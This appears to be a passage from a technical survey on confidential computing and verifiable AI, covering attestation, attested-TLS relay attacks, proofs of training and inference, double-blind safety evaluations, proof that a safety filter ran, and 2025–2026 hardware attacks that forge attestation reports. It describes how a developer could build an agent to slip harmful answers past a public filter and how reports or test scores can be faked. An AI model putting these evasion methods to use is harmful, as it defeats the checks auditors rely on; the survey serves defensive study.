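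The developer can tell the broker to refuse all future requests, but this does not take back a key that a running machine already has. Relying on the broker also means that the machine cannot restart while the broker is offline. CENSUS compares this with an alternative for encrypted disks that needs no outside service, in which the virtual machine creates the key itself and uses a virtual TPM to lock it to the machine's own measurements. However, nobody outside the machine can then revoke the key. A developer with valuable weights would probably choose the broker.

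### Where reference values come from

The hospital needs to know which measurement to expect. If the developer simply supplies it, a match shows only that the machine is running whatever the developer chose.

Published source code lets the hospital, or an expert it hires, see what the program does with patient records. If the program also has a reproducible build, the hospital can calculate the reference value from that code instead of trusting the developer's value.

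A provider might still approve a special version of its software for a single customer, but a public log discourages this. Apple records every production build of Private Cloud Compute in such a log, and according to Unmitigated Risk, its customers' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements appear there. To use a special version against one person, Apple would have to publish that version's measurement where any researcher could notice it.

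A server has many measured parts from several companies, and each update changes some of the measured values. A draft standard in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, defines a common format in which companies could publish these values. According to the draft, it is unrealistic to expect every customer to evaluate attestation evidence herself.

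### What remains in the vendors' hands

CENSUS tried to confirm the reference values on its Google Cloud server, which had Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. The table gives the results as of April 2025.

| Component | Supplier | What CENSUS could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting enclave, which signs the reports | Intel | It rebuilt the program from source code and got the same hash |
| TDX module, which isolates virtual machines | Intel | It found no official way to rebuild the module, so it had to accept Intel's value |
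| Virtual firmware, which starts the virtual machine | Google | A Google tool reproduced the measurement, but the source code was not public |
| Operating system | CENSUS's own Ubuntu image | It predicted some of the startup measurements exactly, but did not attempt one that varied too much |

The customer could therefore check her own software fairly well, but had to trust the vendors for much of what lay beneath it. Google supplied the first code to run inside the protected machine, even though it was supposed to be outside the trusted computing base.

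The signatures also depend on the vendors. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a report and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still look valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the customer has no technical way to rule it out.

Using Intel's attestation service adds another dependency. CENSUS recommends comparing every token with the original report, because otherwise the customer is trusting a web service instead of the chip. During the tests it found a bug, apparently unintentional, and reported it to Intel. These dependencies may be acceptable to a customer mainly worried about a dishonest cloud administrator, but probably not to a government worried about American chip makers or the laws they are subject to.

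### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

The hospital also has to know that the machine described in the report is the one it is connected to. Attested TLS is supposed to ensure this by combining the report with the encryption protocol TLS. In 2026, research led by Sardar showed that common ways of combining them fail.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that the attested TLS protocols it studied check a server's software but not its identity. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the hospital's connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little harm if the other TEE is intact. But if the attacker has broken into one TEE anywhere, perhaps on a machine he owns, he can divert connections to it and read them.

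A related attack, the relay, does not need a second TEE:

1. The attacker intercepts the hospital's connection and answers it himself.
2. He opens his own connection to the genuine virtual machine and forwards the hospital's nonce.
3. The virtual machine returns a valid report containing that nonce.
4. He passes the report on. Every signature and measurement is correct, so the hospital sends its records, encrypted with a key that it shares with the attacker.

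Designers try to prevent this by having the virtual machine include something specific to the connection in the report. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of this idea with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The versions used random numbers from the customer, the server's public key, a value computed from the start of the connection, or some combination of these. ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven.

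The difficulty of the attacks depends on what the report contains. If it contains only a nonce, the attacker just has to forward messages. If it also contains the server's public key, he needs the matching private key, which should never leave the virtual machine. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) mentions two ways he might get it: a bug in the code could leak it, or somebody else might have supplied it to the machine. Stealing the key is still a substantial obstacle, although *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) correctly emphasises that no physical access is required.

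*TEE Anchor* (2026) treats diversion as less serious. It distinguishes weak designs, which include only a nonce, from robust ones, which include the server's certificate, and considers diversion a threat only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack. It proposes proving which organisation the machine belongs to. Considering only physical attacks seems too optimistic about software, since an ordinary bug can leak a private key from a machine in the best-guarded data centre.

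The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while BadRAM, a hardware attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, received 5.3. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Comparing the two scores is a little unfair, because the scoring system rates attacks lower if they require physical access.

### Repairs and the argument over a standard

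The known attacks exploit reports that the server sends during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The connection's final key does not exist yet at that point, so the report cannot depend on it. Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the report after the handshake is complete.

Suppose the hospital's connection to the attacker uses the secret k₁, and the attacker's connection to the virtual machine uses k₂. The virtual machine includes f(k₂) in its report, where f is a one-way function. The hospital expects f(k₁), so the relayed report fails the check. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this approach.

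*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that requires no changes to existing applications. Its system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

Several suppliers have responded:

- Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, published a security advisory in March 2026. Its developers discuss the limits of their design in Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*.
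- The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable prototype in July.
- Privasys, which makes software for TEEs, switched to attestation after the handshake in September.
- For Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists versions before 1.16.0 as affected, which suggests that the newer version contains a fix. But the September draft from Sardar and colleagues still counts Contrast as vulnerable.
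- The same draft also counts Meta's AI system as vulnerable, even though Meta's updated design combines a nonce with the server's public key.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

An IETF working group is trying to agree on a standard. Its charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires the protocol to allow fresh evidence for each connection and calls for researchers to analyse it formally while the group is still writing it. In November 2025, according to the minutes in *SEAT*, the responsible director told the group that nothing was excluded yet. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn in July 2026, but a successor that also attests during the handshake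 was updated on September 20. A rival proposal for attestation after the handshake was updated on September 19. By then the group had adopted only a document on use cases, so suppliers still had no standard to follow. Sardar helped present the rival proposal and so has a stake in the outcome, though anyone can rerun his published ProVerif models.

### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation in public clouds lets customers verify the initial state of their software (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues, 2025), but that state can change afterwards. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine that has already passed attestation and read the data there. Their system also measures the individual application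 before releasing keys, releases them only to that application, and disables the tools for copying its memory. The extra check took about 15 milliseconds.

WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after the measurement, and Trail of Bits found that an attacker could use them to make the approved program load the attacker's code. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have used these tables to add a fake device and read protected memory through it. In both cases the attestation report would still have matched its reference values.

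The rest of a service may run outside the measured machine. An AI agent might run in a TEE but keep its notes in an ordinary database and send requests to ordinary websites. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that protecting one component does not automatically protect the others, and that no established framework yet covers the whole chain.

Finally, approved code can still have bugs. Once somebody finds one that leaks patient records, the hospital and the developer have to remove the program's measurement from their approved lists. Otherwise the hospital will keep sending records to the faulty version, and the broker will keep releasing keys to it.

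## Proving how a model was trained, tested or run

A bank that orders a loan model wants evidence that the supplier trained it with the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The supplier may not want to show the bank the data or the weights. As evidence, it could train the model on attested hardware, let someone repeat a sample of the training steps, or produce a mathematical proof that the computation was correct. The same methods can support a claim about a test score or a single answer from the model.

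### Attesting a fact about a model

Ordinary attestation shows which program a machine started. Property attestation also covers the program's inputs and outputs, so a supplier can prove that a specific model got a given score on a given test without revealing the model or the questions. An early system, Laminator, did this in 2024 for classifiers running in an Intel SGX enclave. All the data and computation had to stay inside the enclave, which ruled out GPUs and large datasets.

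Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the idea to language models. Their program runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. It carries out the requested operation, hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and puts the hashes into the report that the hardware signs. For a training run, the measurements are

H(settings), H(architecture), H(tokenizer), H(dataset), H(trained model), GPU report

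where the tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. For a test, they cover the model, the tokenizer, the questions and the score. PAL\*M can also attest data preparation, dataset statistics, fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), single answers and whole chats. As with Atlas's records, the bank could follow a chain of reports from an answer back to the prepared data.

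The bank also needs a reference value for the dataset from somebody it trusts, such as a regulator that has inspected the data.

### Hashing records in random order

A large training set does not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them. If the program hashed the whole dataset at the start, the operator could swap a record afterwards. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Because training reads records in random order, the result must not depend on the order. Sentry achieves this by adding up the records' hashes, and PAL\*M's incremental multiset hash multiplies them instead. For three records,

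MSH = h(r₁ ‖ 1) · h(r₂ ‖ 2) · h(r₃ ‖ 3) mod q

Suppose q is 23 and the three hashes are 5, 7 and 9. If the program reads the records in order, it computes 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 12 when divided by 23, and then 12 × 9 = 108, which leaves 16. If it starts with record 3, it computes 9 × 5 = 45, which leaves 22, and then 22 × 7 = 154, which again leaves 16. If the operator alters record 2 so that its hash becomes 11, the result is 12, which does not match the original 16.

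The number attached to each record guards against reordering. The operator's disk could return record 3 when the program asks for record 2, and record 2 when it asks for record 3. The program would still see the same three records, but in an order the operator chose, which can bias a model. Because the program hashes r₃ ‖ 2 and r₂ ‖ 3 in this case, the product will almost certainly be wrong.

The real q has 2,048 bits, and hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds. The method assumes the program reads every record exactly once. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, the paper recommends a Merkle tree.

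### What PAL\*M costs

The table compares running times with and without PAL\*M's measurements. In the rows that involve a dataset, the data was on disk.

| Operation | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
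| A chat of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Computing statistics of a large text collection | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| A single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report each overhead as a share of the longer time, which makes large overheads look smaller. The job with a single prompt took three times as long, but they report the overhead as 66%. Most of that time was spent hashing the weights, which takes about 27 seconds regardless of how many prompts follow. A provider could presumably avoid most of the overhead by hashing the weights once and keeping them in protected memory.

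Both columns were measured on a machine already in confidential mode, so the difference between them does not include the slowdown from confidential computing itself. The largest model had eight billion parameters and ran on one GPU. The paper leaves for later work the problem of attesting a training run on many machines, some of which might misbehave.

### What the formal check covers

The team used Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, to check four versions of the protocol, which differed in whether the data was in memory or on disk and whether the result was public or secret. Tamarin found no attacks on any of them.

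The check has two gaps. For data on disk, the team had to prove by hand that a matching multiset hash means the program received the original records. The model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one unit, so it does not cover an operator who reassigns the GPU.

PAL\*M's guarantees don't cover side channels, denial of service or physical attacks, such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU. An operator who can forge a TDX report could therefore attest to any score.

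The supplier can mislead the bank even with genuine reports, by running a test 20 times and showing only the best result. The bank can make this harder by issuing a random challenge that expires quickly, or by asking for a report on a whole session instead of one answer.

### Repeating a sample of the steps

Proof-of-learning does not need special hardware. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and a checker repeats parts of it:

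1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the settings and the starting weights.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, together with a list of the batches used since the last save. These saved versions are called checkpoints, and their hashes go into a Merkle tree.
3. Afterwards, the checker picks some checkpoints at random and receives the weights and the next few batches.
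4. The checker repeats those steps and compares the result with what the developer recorded.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking how a model was trained, explains why the checker cannot simply retrain the model and compare the final weights. Two training runs done honestly from different random starting weights produce different final weights, and both results are valid. But a few training steps from a known checkpoint with known batches have only one correct result, apart from rounding.

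If a fraction f of the steps is false and the checker tests k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a developer misreports 1% of training steps and a verifier checks 300 steps at random, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported step. This works well against a developer who skips much of the training to save money. A saboteur may need to change far fewer steps. If a saboteur feeds the model undeclared data in 250 of 100,000 steps, 300 checks will miss all of them about 47% of the time.

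A developer can also forge the training record. Starting from a stolen model, they can invent checkpoints that lead to it and adjust the data until each step seems to reproduce. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite two papers on such weaknesses, including "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think". Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem.

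Proof-of-training-data is meant to show that a model was trained only on the declared data. It adds tests of whether each checkpoint has memorized the batches in its record. These work because a model usually predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen. They are much weaker without a record made during training. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests on a finished model cannot reliably determine whether a particular example was in its training data.

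Re-execution requires the checker to see the weights and data, so the parties must trust the checker to keep them secret. For agreements between rival states, Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The bank and its supplier could use an auditor they both trust, or run the checks in a TEE, though they would then again be relying on the chip maker.

### When two honest machines disagree

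Computers round most results of arithmetic with fractions, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a GPU may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers one after another. The order can change even on one machine, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that it often depends on how many requests the server is handling. The tiny differences this causes can change one token in a language model's output, and every later token may then differ too. A checker who insists on an exact match would therefore accuse honest providers, but allowing some difference gives dishonest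 ones room to cheat.

Several systems make the results match exactly:

- **Fixing the order.** RepOps, a software library that Allen and colleagues describe, performs operations in the same order on every machine.
- **Recording the rounding.** Another method in their survey computes with extra precision, rounds after each step and logs selected rounding decisions so that a checker can repeat them.
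- **Imitating the GPU.** *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the undocumented rounding of NVIDIA's matrix circuits, so an auditor can match the results of an unmodified GPU.
- **Controlling the whole system.** *EigenAI* (2026) makes inference deterministic on GPUs, so that a simple comparison of outputs can settle a dispute.

*OPEN-1B* goes furthest in proving how a model was trained. Anyone can repeat any step of the model's pretraining on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get bit-for-bit identical results. But the run is open, so none of it is hidden from the person checking it.

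*TAO* (2025) accepts small numerical differences between results rather than requiring an exact match. It sets an error limit for each type of operation, based on the mathematics of rounding and measurements on real hardware. If somebody disputes a result, the two sides compare their committed intermediate values until they find the one operation on which they disagree, and only that operation needs checking. This lets providers keep their usual software, whereas exact methods tend to slow it down or restrict the choice of hardware.

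*DiFR* tests statistically whether a provider's outputs are consistent with the model it promised. One version compresses the model's internal values into short fingerprints. MATS, a research programme, reports that this version could distinguish a model quantized to four bits from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens. The method is very useful against a provider who saves money on every answer, but less so against someone who alters a few answers in ways that look like ordinary variation.

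### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without learning anything else. A model provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. With each answer, it proves that it knows weights matching the commitment and that an agreed function produces the answer from those weights and the user's prompt. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip maker.

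Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2). Multiplying B by r gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by the result gives (63, 143). C times r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, C times r would have been (63, 145), and the claim would have failed.

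Checking the product of two n × n matrices takes roughly n² operations, while the usual way of multiplying them takes n³. The provider must not be able to predict the random numbers in r, because they could then choose errors that cancel out. Practical systems derive these numbers by hashing the provider's commitments. They also run the checks on committed values instead of open ones, and use random masks to hide anything the checks would otherwise reveal.

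These proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime, so the provider has to convert the model from its usual fractional arithmetic to integers. The numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around. Modulo 13, for instance, 9 + 6 equals 2, so a cheat could pass off 2 as the correct sum.

### How large a model can be

In April 2026, Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described zero-knowledge proofs as too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic and several academic cryptographers presented FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

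The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves whole replies exactly but does not hide the weights. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system. The figures for zkLLM's proof size and time come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 32 billion |
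| Proving time | 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers 1,024 tokens of text but checks only the token that comes next. At 111 tokens per second, each checked token takes about nine seconds of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token in a reply by a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, which chatbots usually use to pick among likely tokens, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

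*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That price could be affordable for a disputed loan decision, but hardly for every chatbot message.

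Sable's proofs expose some internal values, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. A user can then check the model's answer without a computer that could run it.

### The proved model is not quite the usual one

Converting a model to integers changes some of its answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model on 6.8% of tokens in one collection of text and 9.4% in another.

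A provider could serve the integer model, as Solberg recommends. If it serves the usual model but bases its proofs on the integer one, an honest provider will sometimes fail to produce a proof. Song adds that these failures depend on hidden values inside the model, so over many requests they could leak information about the model.

FlashProve-Next instead checks random parts of the model's normal computation and allows for rounding. Its default thresholds are loose enough that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. It is meant to catch a provider who sends whole requests to a cheaper model. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, a version with 153 samples took 450 seconds. Song has not yet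 finished the argument that this version reveals nothing about the weights.

Another method uses even less computing power by checking only a few random paths through a committed record of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12.4 milliseconds. But every proof reveals the weights along the chosen path, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

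### Proving training

Training is much harder to prove because it repeats a larger computation many thousands of times. In 2024, proving a single training step of VGG11, an old image classifier, took about 15 minutes. Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step for fine-tuning a small add-on to a language model. At 25 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take almost three days. Their figures are encouraging, but another group needs to confirm them.

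*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. A proof for a 512-token challenge took from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights seems to add about two minutes per billion parameters, or nearly half an hour for the largest model. But 512 tokens is a tiny sample of a training run, and nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof for the complete pretraining of a large language model.

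At Sable's speed for Qwen2.5-32B, proving only the model's predictions for a trillion training tokens would take about 700 years on one GPU. The gradients and weight updates would also need proofs.

| | Attested execution | Re-execution of samples | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank must trust | The chip makers, the measured program and the absence of physical attacks | The checker, and that no forged record can pass | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
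| Cost | About 1% to 13% for most jobs in PAL\*M's tests, plus the cost of confidential mode | Storing checkpoints and repeating the sampled steps | Roughly 70 to 95 times ordinary processing for FlashProve |
| Largest model shown | 8 billion parameters in PAL\*M | About 1 billion in OPEN-1B, with every training step repeatable | 400.7 billion for inference, 13 billion for a training sample |
| What stays hidden | Weights and data, from the bank and from the machine's operator | Nothing from the checker; the bank sees only the verdict | Weights and training data, from the bank but not from whoever runs the model |

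A zero-knowledge proof does not hide a prompt from the provider, because the provider needs the prompt to run the model and produce the proof. A hospital that wants to keep its prompts private would still need a TEE or computation on encrypted data.

### A safety test with secrets on both sides

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about half of 31 models showed strong evidence that test questions had leaked into their training data. Auditors want to keep their questions secret, but developers rarely hand over their models' weights, so an auditor normally has to send the questions to the developer's own servers.

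In November 2026, Trask and colleagues described a test that kept both the model and the questions secret. The earlier trial with Anthropic had used stand-ins, but this one used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model. The questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, came from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Both sides sent their material in encrypted form to a protected H100 server in Google's cloud. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI, then decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions about harmful content.

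Each side has to approve the code before it runs, but the code may contain secrets too. The design lets a developer black out parts of the code if software confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. In this test, rewriting Google's code to fit that rule was too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it.

The test also relied heavily on Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and signed the result of the attestation check. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from source and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues say the method works if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. That condition is less reassuring when the cloud provider is also the company the auditor wants to hide the questions from. Running the same test in a competitor's cloud, with an independent attestation service,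 would be more convincing.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

People who use someone else's AI agent, such as a bot in a chat group, usually can't tell whether its developer has installed the promised safety filter. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public filter and a program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs into a TEE in Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures this code before the developer loads the private agent. Each answer can come with a signed report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

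The team simulated a developer who changed the filter, the report or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. The system added about 34% to the response time. It also needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01, because the whole filter program has to fit in protected memory.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter has to be public, a malicious developer can study it and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. The agent itself is not measured, so it may be able to bypass the filter altogether if a flaw lets it run commands inside the TEE.

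In the test, the Llama Guard model also ran outside the TEE, on an online service that the measured program called. The report could show that the program was written to get a verdict from this service, but the user still had to trust the service to run the real Llama Guard.

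## How hardware protections have been broken, and the repairs

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers forged attestation reports on Intel and AMD servers, which undermines any claims about a model that rely on such reports. Some of the attacks require opening the server and inserting a small circuit board, while others need only software that a cloud operator already controls.

### Confidentiality: recovering secrets from encrypted memory

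A confidential server encrypts its memory, but the wires between the processor and the memory modules are exposed. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, made public in October 2025, in which an interposer on these wires records the encrypted traffic. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

The attack works because writing the same data to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program writes a secret key to one address, one bit at a time, and the attacker sees the encrypted values X, Y, Y, X. The attacker can't decrypt them, but knows that the key is either 0110 or 1001, and learning any one bit reveals which.

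Chuang and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea against the Intel program that certifies a server's attestation keys. When the program signs something, its secret key determines which entries it looks up in a table. By matching the encrypted entries, the team recovered the key from a single signature. They could then sign a report for any program on any computer, even one with no TEE, and the report would appear to come from a genuine, fully patched Intel machine.

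Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking into an NVIDIA chip. Customers rely on the CPU report when deciding whether to trust the GPU, so by forging the CPU report, the team could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran a chatbot's user interface and a programming tool without any protection, and both passed NVIDIA's check.

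AMD's newest server chips can stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. They don't stop someone from intercepting the encrypted data on the wires between the processor and memory, so researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these chips.

According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a team from ETH Zurich and Google used Skyfall, an attack that became public in November 2026, to extract secrets from AMD's confidential virtual machines. The attack requires only control of the hypervisor, not a circuit board.

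Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. To save time, AMD's chips use a short hash of an item's address to guess where it is in the cache, then check the full address. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own summary, explains that two addresses can share a hash, so an attacker who reads his own data can make the chip briefly pick up someone else's data instead. The chip discards the result, but the timing of its instructions can still reveal that data.

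The team also found that if the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache without the usual cleanup. They used this to recover a disk-encryption key. They had altered the victim's operating system to pause while the key was accessible, but they say a real attacker could step through an unaltered machine until the right moment. AMD has issued a fix.

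### Freshness: writes that never arrive

DDRop, from September 2026, makes a protected machine use old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues built an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write and stops the error signal from reaching the processor. Suppose the hospital withdraws a nurse's access to patient records. If the write that changes "allowed" to "withdrawn" is discarded, the old entry stays in memory and decrypts correctly, so the nurse still has access.

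The parts for one interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and the research behind the design. Installing it takes a few minutes, and after that the attack runs entirely in software. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier interposers for DDR5, the memory in current servers, could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice, and the team is publishing the board design and attack code.

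On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded the writes that should have cleared a new address table. The table therefore kept contents that the attacker had prepared, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.

- **Reading a victim's memory.** They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the hypervisor may read everything. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Afterwards they restored the original settings, and the victim showed no sign of the intrusion.
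- **Forging a report.** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's software then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attacker doesn't have to steal a key, because the genuine one signs for him.

Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a check code to data in memory. It would stop the debug attack but not the forged report. DDRop also works on AMD SEV-SNP, where it can make a protected machine continue with old data, but the team demonstrated forged reports only on Intel TDX.

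### Integrity: an attack with software alone

*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, breaks AMD SEV-SNP without touching the memory wires. When a server starts, AMD's security processor fills in the table that records who owns each memory page. The attacker redirects these writes to a graphics card's memory. The team believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card returns the right ones. Startup therefore finishes normally, although part of the real table was never filled in.

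The hypervisor can then change the table's protections. The team read and altered a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which every GPU server has. The researchers tested it on one current AMD chip and think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model, so the attack is in scope. The company lists corrected security firmware dated August 12, but as of November it planned to send server makers the wider firmware update in December.

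Several other software attacks on SEV-SNP appeared in 2026. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes one from January that affects five generations of AMD processors and can, under certain conditions, give an attacker control of a virtual machine. In the Fabricked attack, a malicious BIOS leaves the chip's memory routing unlocked, so the security processor's writes to the ownership table are lost (Tom's Hardware). *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that gives the security processor and the main cores different views of the same memory.

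Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all exploit the division of work between AMD's security processor and the rest of the chip. The security processor sets up the protections, but it reaches the memory through parts that an attacker can influence. Mior and Fabricked are separate flaws, so fixing one does not fix the other. Customers should probably expect more attacks of this kind.

### GPUs: leaks between neighbours, and flipped bits

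Other customers can also learn something about a model without controlling the server. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory, and by default the driver moves a page into the GPU's own memory after 256 reads. A cloud company can split the GPU among several tenants using a feature that NVIDIA advertises as providing strong isolation, but Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that the tenants share the counters and the driver. A tenant can time how long its own pages take to move and so tell what another tenant is doing.

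Researchers trained a classifier on measurements from one data centre and used it at another to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. For a small model handling one request at a time, they also estimated the combined length of prompt and answer to within 4.6 tokens on average.

NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue. It told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that the leak is coarse and that tenants who distrust each other do not share the fast link between the chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not depend on sharing that link. They suggest giving each tenant separate counters, which would need a hardware change, and isolating the driver.

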